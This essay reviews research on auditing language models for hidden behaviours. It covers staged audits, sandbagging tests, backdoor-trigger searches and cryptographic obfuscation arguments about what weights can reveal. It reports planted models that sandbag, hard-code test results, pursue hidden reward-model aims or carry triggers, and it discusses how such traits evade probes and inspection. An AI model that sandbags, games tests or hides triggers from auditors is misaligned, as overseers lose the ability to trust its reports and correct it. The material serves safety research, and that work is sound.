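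With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting the agent prefill the model's answers, or have the model write user messages or continue plain text, made almost no difference. But when another model generated many varied prompts for these techniques and ran them automatically, the success rate rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for plain text.

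The results of the five white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. Some models had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Among these, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from sample conversations. On models that had received the stronger training against confession, the tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

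One of these tools, honesty steering, is meant to make the model more honest by adding a fixed vector to its activations. It reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions.

White-box tools did help with some behaviours. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, and chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised the number to 8, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) raised it to 14. However, two of the automated prompting tools reached 15.

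A low score can also mean that the auditor doesn't know how to use the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also made poor use of black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did so, which helps explain why automating this technique worked so much better.

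### When a model's explanations mislead

A white-box tool can seem useful just because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this from a real benefit of access to internals. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of ten facts. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a false explanation, and a third to give none.

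Every auditor saw the same ten decisions by a model and predicted its decisions in 90 other cases. Some also received the model's explanation, obtained by prefilling, or the output of a white-box tool. The most successful white-box tool calculated relevance scores, which are estimates of how much each fact contributed to a decision, made by tracing the decision back through the network. The table shows how often the predictions were right, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

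| What the auditor used | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Ten decisions and a search for rules that fit them | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

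When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false, asking gave slightly worse results than not asking, while relevance scores still helped. Simpler gradient-based scores also helped, but the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method that traces the network's internal circuits gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly revealed which facts were in the prompt. The relevance scores came closer to showing which facts affected the decision.

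Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help a perfect predictor. The gain in accuracy is at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information about the answer, in nats, that the tool adds to the examples, the explanation and the new case. A tool that adds no information therefore gives no gain, and a gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits.

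But real auditors aren't perfect, and a tool may help them use information they already have. The last row of the table suggests that this happened. A program given the general form of the rules searched for ones that fitted the ten decisions. Without any internals, it did almost as well as the relevance scores when explanations were false. Relevance scores also helped most, by about ten percentage points over the examples alone, when auditors saw only three decisions and the model gave no explanation or a false one. They helped less as the number of examples grew. Both results fit the view that internals mostly save queries and computation.

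A medical experiment also found that prompting works best when a model states its reasons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten biased answers, and described the bias it suspected. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the better the agent did with prompting alone (correlation 0.79). Adding any of three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding an age bias.

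### Fine-tuning as a test

The auditors in these experiments examined or steered a model without retraining it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether being able to fine-tune a model helps auditors. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In their main experiment, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests. The other three were benign, though two of those had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors.

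A blue team of three or four people first spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to fine-tune them or use gradients. They read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in activations. They identified Oak but missed Cedar and suspected all three benign models, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would produce a result this bad or worse 19% of the time.

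The probes correctly pointed to deception in Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on this. The probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the team couldn't reliably distinguish the useful evidence in the activations from false alarms.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked how much the models' scores improved. Cedar improved so much that the team raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one benign model. But they now wrongly cleared Oak, because they ran out of time before they could fine-tune it on the one kind of task where it underperformed. This left them with two correct classifications out of five.

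After the experiment, Taylor and colleagues found that this training would have raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 percentage points. But an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, since one benign model gained 10 points on a difficult science test. They concluded that removing sandbagging by fine-tuning may be easier than establishing whether it was there.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to describe their own behaviour. They started with about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B whose unusual behaviours they knew, and trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made each version report its behaviour when asked. An auditor can add the same adapter to another fine-tuned version of the model and ask it similar questions.

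On the AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 44% for the best white-box tool. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the best prompting tool, but the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0%, so the adapter may have little or no advantage over good prompting. The adapter helped more with a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, whose answers revealed two of its 52 known behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. Even with the adapter, its answers never revealed that its underlying aim was to get high scores from the reward model.

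Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on Cedar and Oak. The two models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, while AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, did so in 15.8%. The difference would justify further investigation, but false reports are too common for a single response to be strong evidence of sandbagging.

The adapter works best for finding what fine-tuning has changed in the model it was trained on. When Shenoy and colleagues added two hidden behaviours after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the behaviours were already present in the model during the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. An auditor looking for something that came from a developer's original training would face the second, harder case.

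In these two studies, fine-tuning produced clearer gains than most attempts to interpret activations. It requires access to the weights, or at least to a service that lets auditors retrain the model, but not an understanding of how the network works. The evidence is still thin, because Taylor and colleagues' result comes from one team, which also had more time and experience with the models by the second phase.

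### Recognising an altered model

Reading internals has been most successful when auditors could compare a fine-tuned model with the original it was trained from. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. They looked at which words these differences made more likely, and added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its writing changed.

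An AI agent with the activation differences and five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without the differences had 50 prompts and identified it for 39%. For more specific details, the rates were 30% and 1%. Without sending any prompts of its own, the agent with the differences still identified the general purpose for 82% of the models.

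The differences revealed so much partly because the fine-tuning data were uniform. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve by always leaning slightly towards cakes, whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could on average identify no more than the general topic. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

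Finding a trigger is harder. Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe tests on models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, some of which they had trained to respond to harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The examiner had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but didn't have the training data. One test measured the direction in the activations associated with refusing a request. This direction was too similar in altered and unaltered models to be useful for detection.

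Hughes and colleagues then tried more than 12,000 words and word fragments one at a time, which requires only querying the models. The planted trigger often produced the misbehaviour, but so did many other words, because the fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. Two gradient-guided searches also found prompts that produced the misbehaviour, but neither recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each word disturbed the weights involved in refusals, recovered it 42% of the time.

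An examiner could therefore often tell that something was wrong with a model without identifying its trigger. Both of the more successful searches looked for short triggers, and a scan of individual words would probably miss a trigger that depended on a longer combination of words or on the meaning of the prompt.

### What a planted secret can show

In these experiments, internals helped most when auditors had the original model for comparison or when the model's explanations were false. Prompting did as well or better when the right prompt could elicit the hidden property. This pattern may not hold for real audits, because researchers planted all the hidden properties.

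The way researchers plant a property in a model affects how easily it can be detected from the model's internals. Szablewski and colleagues compared 61 models of about a billion weights each, which had been taught one of three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food, by one of seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but white-box tools still revealed the habit much more clearly in some models than in others. No training method consistently made the habit easiest to detect. The habit was often harder to detect when it was taught as part of the original model's later training, which is closer to how an unintended habit might arise. It was usually harder still when one model had learned it from another's outputs.

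Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an early version of their experiment, white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

The training used to create test models can also make their internals harder to read. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method because the originals had lost some general ability. The logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that recovered the most ability. A white-box tool may therefore do badly on a test model partly because training damaged the model.

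*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar audits to evaluate tools but says it is unclear whether their results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Such behaviours might be spread across more of the network and be harder to read. But a model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to think about when to do it, which could leave more evidence in its activations or written reasoning than Cedar and Oak did.

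Auditors also know that there is probably something to find. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, so a tool that produces many false leads can still score well if one lead is correct. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, three of the five models were benign, and three of the four mistakes in the first phase were false alarms.

False alarms are also a problem for newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested one such tool on tasks like detecting that a model had made something up or been misled by a hint, and found ways to reduce the tool's false claims. The tool's results on every task improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made them worse.

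### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Taylor and colleagues gave the same people extra access after they had spent 160 hours on the models, so the effect of fine-tuning can't be separated from the effects of additional time and experience. A cleaner test would randomly assign teams to different levels of access and give them the same number of hours. But this would take many hours of work, since the blue team spent 48 person-hours per model and still got most of them wrong.

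Computation is harder to equalise. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much the agent could write but didn't count its tools' output towards that limit. An automated prompting tool could therefore run the model many more times than an agent using ordinary chat, which may explain part of the difference between 35.5% and 58.0%. Minder and colleagues' method ran two models on 10,000 short texts, while the agent without it could send at most 50 prompts.

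Zhong and colleagues came closer by giving every auditor the same ten decisions. But if relevance scores take about as much computation as a gradient, or roughly three ordinary runs, an auditor without internals could have seen 30 decisions with the same amount. Wang and colleagues accounted for this by giving the agent 15 turns and counting each use of a white-box tool as two. How heavily to count the use of internals depends on what is scarce in a real audit, which could be computing time, experts' time or the number of queries a company allows.

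Auditors' skill also affects the results. An agent that can't follow up a useful clue will make any tool look ineffective, and an expert in interpretability may write mediocre prompts. Researchers could give both sides equally capable auditors and equal time to practise with their tools. They could also repeat the comparison with stronger agents, which might benefit from a tool that confuses Claude Haiku 4.5.

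A fair test should also include models with nothing hidden in them, and auditors shouldn't know how many of these there are. If half the models were like this, an auditor who called every model suspicious would be right only half the time.

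## What the theorems do and do not imply for interpretability

Staged audits show how particular tools performed on particular models, so people sometimes turn to obfuscation theory for a more general answer. The theorems alone don't establish any of the three claims people argue for: that weights must reveal more than testing does, that nobody can hope to read them, or that testing is enough, at least in principle, to reveal a system's goals.

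### Argument 1: code always leaks, so weights must reveal more than behaviour

1. No method can turn every program into code that reveals only what queries reveal.
2. A neural network at fixed precision is a program.
3. So every network's weights reveal something that testing doesn't.
4. So an examiner who reads the weights will learn more about whether the network is safe.

Barak and colleagues proved the first claim, and the second is sound. The third doesn't follow, because they proved only that some programs have code that reveals more than testing does, however it is obfuscated. If a network computes the parity of an unknown subset of its inputs, a tester can learn the whole function from a few queries, and reading the weights reveals nothing more about it.

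For functions that testers can't learn, the weights provide a working copy, but having that copy doesn't tell anyone whether the network is safe.

Even if a network's weights reveal something that testing does not, it does not follow that they reveal something about safety. The secrets that leak in the proof were planted by a designer who wanted readers of the code to be able to extract them, whereas a developer with something to hide would try to prevent extraction. Programs with hidden triggers are among those that examiners fear most, and such a trigger could easily be a test for a secret target, which Wichs and Zirdelis showed how to obfuscate if learning with errors is hard.

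The theorem does show that, if factoring is hard, there are networks for which feasible testing cannot replace access to the weights.

### Argument 2: obfuscation works, so interpretability can't

1. An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) exists.
2. It hides how a program works from every efficient reader.
3. So nobody can efficiently find out how a neural network works.

The first claim is likely but unproved. The second is roughly right, although iO hides only what can differ between equivalent programs of the same size. The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because it is about networks that nobody has obfuscated. Good ciphers exist, but a letter is still readable if nobody has encrypted it.

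The 2022 theorem of Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir comes closer to real training. As ARC describes it, they modified the Random Fourier Features training method to produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect from the weights. The attack still requires a dishonest developer. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson says that other researchers have pointed out technical issues with the paper and that the situation needs more work.

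People disagree about whether ordinary training can produce anything like an obfuscated program. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) sums up the sceptical view as "SGD is not a cryptographer", referring to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The best reason for this view is that a network's later layers have to use what its earlier layers compute. Training shaped both in small steps and without a secret key, so a second network should usually be able to learn to read the same activations. The best reason against it is that if developers train a model until some readable warning sign disappears, they may get a model that still misbehaves but no longer shows the sign. The same paper hypothesises that ordinary safety training can play the role of the attacker in the cryptographic proofs. No theorem settles the question, because all the proofs assume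 that somebody scrambles the program on purpose.

### What a proponent of interpretability has to give up

A weaker version of the second argument holds. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient method of reading weights can find the hidden triggers in every network.

The earlier argument about hiding a trigger in an obfuscated program also applies to neural networks, because threshold neurons can act as logic gates. Someone could obfuscate a harmless network and a version of the same size with a secret trigger, then write each result as the weights of a new network. The new networks would be far too slow to use today, but an inspection method that approved 95% of the obfuscated harmless networks would also approve about 95% of the obfuscated networks with triggers.

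Proponents of interpretability therefore can't promise a fast procedure that takes any weights file and correctly reports whether it contains a trigger. They can still hope for methods that work on networks trained in ordinary ways, which they mostly study. They can also aim for a method that approves a network only when it can fully explain the network's behaviour. Such a method would never approve a network with a hidden trigger, but it would have to reject harmless networks it couldn't explain. At present it would reject every large language model, since nobody can fully explain one.

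The theorems most limit outside examiners who get their weights from a supplier they don't trust, because the supplier can choose a network on which the examiners' method fails. Developers can record how they trained the model, but a complete record of a large training run would be enormous, so it matters whether a summary would be enough.

Aaronson relays a version of this question from Neyman at ARC. Let *x* be all the training data and random choices, and *f*(*x*) the finished model, which is much shorter than *x*. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from *x* but infeasible to compute from *f*(*x*). Neyman asks whether there is always a summary of *x* that is about as long as the model, is easy to produce, and makes those facts easy to compute.

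Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample based on the RSA cipher. The "model" is *b*^*x* mod *N*, where *N* is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and *x* is a very long number. Someone who knows *x* can also compute *c*^*x* mod *N* for any other number *c*, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently from the model alone. The remainder when *x* is divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is a short summary of *x*. For example, if *N* is 55, the primes are 5 and 11, and (5 − 1)(11 − 1) is 40. If *x* is 1,003, the remainder is 3, so 2^1,003 mod 55 equals 2³, or 8. But for a large *N*, producing this summary seems to require knowing the primes. If Aaronson is right, the full record would sometimes help an examiner even though nobody could feasibly condense it.

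### Argument 3: a goal is a matter of behaviour, so testing is enough in principle

1. Two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation have the same goals.
2. So a goal is a property of the function.
3. Unlimited queries reveal every property of the function.
4. So testing can, in principle, reveal a system's goals.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion has little practical use if a goal affects behaviour only when a rare trigger appears. Someone who accepts the argument can still want to read the weights to save work.

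Its first premise has respectable support. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) traces the idea to Donald Davidson, who asked in 1973 how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. Some philosophers think that to have a desire is just to be disposed to act in certain ways, or to behave in ways best explained by ascribing desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories of these two kinds imply that language agents (AI agents built on language models) have beliefs and desires. The premise also makes practical sense, because someone who only wants to predict whether a system will cause harm doesn't need a distinction that never affects what the system does.

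The premise is less convincing for a system that somebody may later modify. Two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, so an examiner concerned with future versions has a reason to care how a network computes its function.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why behaviour may mislead. An agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with bad goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square. In one test, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

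We can't tell from the moves alone whether the agent was pursuing the key for its own sake or mistakenly treating it as necessary. In other tests, Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers on the agent's activations and recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks wrong on the real grid may make sense given where the agent represents the goal to be.

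This is evidence that internals help, but it doesn't refute the argument. More tests could also separate the two explanations of the key, for instance by changing what the agent is told about it. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, namely that the agent acts optimally and the experimenter can design its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions.

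### Goals as part of a program's form

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974 by giving the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain. Chalmers proposes the equivalent for AI, with the interpreter starting from a network's structure, weights, activations and history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes goals as internal representations that control behaviour and can be combined, as when a runner wants to finish a marathon and avoid injury. On views like these, whether a system has a goal may depend partly on how it produces its behaviour.

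Two programs can behave identically when steering a robot to column 12, row 4 of a 15 × 15 grid, even though they work differently. One is a planner that stores the numbers 12 and 4, moves the robot sideways until the column matches, and then moves it up or down. The other is a table that lists the correct move for each of the 225 squares. Only the planner contains anything that looks like a stored goal. Changing its 12 to a 3 sends the robot to a new square, while producing the same change in behaviour with the table means rewriting 150 entries. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them.

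*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) makes a similar case about intelligence. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. After each message from the user, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. Block rules out only certain mechanisms, such as looking up answers, so Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could still be intelligent.

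If Lewis and Block are right about goals, iO can hide them. Once the planner is padded to the size of the table and both programs are obfuscated, no efficient reader can tell which program an obfuscated copy came from, or therefore whether the original had a stored goal. If behaviour alone determines whether a program has a goal, both programs have it, obfuscation can't remove it, and 225 tests reveal it.

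This also limits what Chalmers calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of an AI system and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. If only planners have goals, no efficient thought logger can work on every program, because it would have to list a goal for the obfuscated planner and none for the obfuscated table.

A defender of thought logging could reply that obfuscation may remove the planner's goal, because it changes the program's form. On that view, a developer could remove a system's goals by obfuscating it, without changing anything it does, so this notion of "goal" would be of little use for safety.

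Block's own machine is much too large for iO to matter. A person typing 60 words a minute from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could produce about 10^16,916 different sequences in an hour. Even if only a tiny fraction of these are sensible, nobody could store them. Since iO compares only programs of equal size, it would apply to this machine and a compact program only if somebody padded the compact one to the same impossible size.

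In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject attempts to find goals in either behaviour or internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, even an examiner with full access to a readable network may have no objective answer to find about its goals.

### When several explanations fit the same network

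The planner and the table are easy to tell apart because somebody wrote them. A trained network may match several descriptions at once.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two bits. They found 85 parts of it that computed XOR perfectly without the rest, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

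As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that networks that perform more tasks may be less ambiguous, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

Language models show a milder version of the same problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the question about Simba made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each switch the model's preference. This happened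 in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a researcher could easily mistake a group of neurons for the place where a model stores information. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

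Subnetworks with different wiring can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 text-copying subnetworks from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The subnetworks looked different, even between extractions that used words of the same frequency. Yet those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model a shared core did at least 99% as well as the full subnetworks. When Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, the same tests detected the difference.

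Finding one subnetwork that behaves like a planner is not enough to show that a network "contains a planner". If every explanation that fits includes a stored target, the claim may be justified. If a lookup table fits equally well, there may be no fact about which one the network uses. This problem is unrelated to cryptography, because an obfuscator hides which program somebody started from, whereas here the weights are fully visible and still support several descriptions.

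Méloux and colleagues point out that having more than one explanation of a network may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control it. It matters to an examiner looking for triggers if the explanations make different predictions. Two explanations can fit every input anyone has tried and disagree about an untried one. The examiner then has to run the network on that input or find a reason to prefer one explanation.

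### What the practical positions need from the theorems

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers need to understand their models before they become too powerful. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) summarises the essay as treating this understanding as a prerequisite for safe deployment. Amodei set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The published audits of 2026 fall well short of that goal, though many used fairly weak AI agents as auditors.

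Amodei's position doesn't depend on any theorem, and no theorem contradicts it. The goal is to find most problems, and Anthropic can observe its own training. But a promise to find every problem in any model would be false if iO and one-way functions exist.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to detect deception with high reliability, and recommended using both as layers in a broader defence. Nanda's practical reasons are that current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained and that failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. In December 2025, Nanda's team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to developing methods that help with specific tasks. The 2026 audits fit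 this approach, since different tools succeeded on different models.

Obfuscation theory would support a stronger claim than Nanda's, but only about networks that somebody has deliberately obfuscated. Nanda's doubts are about ordinary trained models and would be just as reasonable if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) turned out to be impossible.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) is more critical, arguing that researchers can probably achieve almost anything they want from interpretability more easily without it. For example, a company that discovered deception in a language model would more likely have found it by ordinary prompting. Segerie also argues that listing a model's features and looking for dangerous ones won't work, because a feature that responds to guns may only help the model recognise them, and dangerous abilities such as hacking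 come from many harmless parts working together. Segerie does consider one use promising, finding a system's goal and replacing it with a better one, though this would work on the planner but not on the table.

Segerie also quotes Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception while somebody examines it, just as a cleaning robot in a factory needn't have plans for a jungle. This is a good objection to relying on activations, which show only what a model computes on the inputs it receives. It is a weaker objection to reading weights, which determine what the model would do on every input. Chalmers similarly distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from dormant ones, which it would encode in its weights.

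Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, argued against Segerie's critique in a public debate, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, in September 2023. Later audits partly support Segerie, since prompting often did at least as well as white-box tools. His critique doesn't depend on any obfuscation theorem. The Black-Box Hypothesis, if true, would partly support it, but only for methods that must work on every circuit.

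Aaronson is the only one of the four whose position depends on the theorems. Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical and fears that methods found by trial and error will stop working on a superintelligent system. Theorists can ask what someone can learn from a network's weights in polynomial time that black-box access wouldn't reveal. Aaronson expects that, in the worst case, cryptography can hide some information about a network's behaviour. That expectation depends on assumptions such as the hardness of learning with errors, and the lattice results of November 2026 did not break the unstructured version of that problem.

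Aaronson considers networks that nobody has deliberately obfuscated in light of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture is that extremely unlikely properties of a circuit have explanations short enough to check. Aaronson doubts this and suspects that networks with such a property may usually have it for some inscrutable reason. ARC stated the conjecture for random reversible circuits, which may differ from neural networks in ways that matter.

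Aaronson and John Dunbar therefore worked out which random networks the conjecture could sensibly cover. With some types of neuron, a deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, leaving nothing for the conjecture to explain. They proved that for networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs become almost unrelated exactly when a neuron's average output on Gaussian inputs is zero. ReLU neurons have a positive average, so they meet this condition only if one subtracts that average. Theorists can now ask the question about neural networks directly, though the conjecture remains open.
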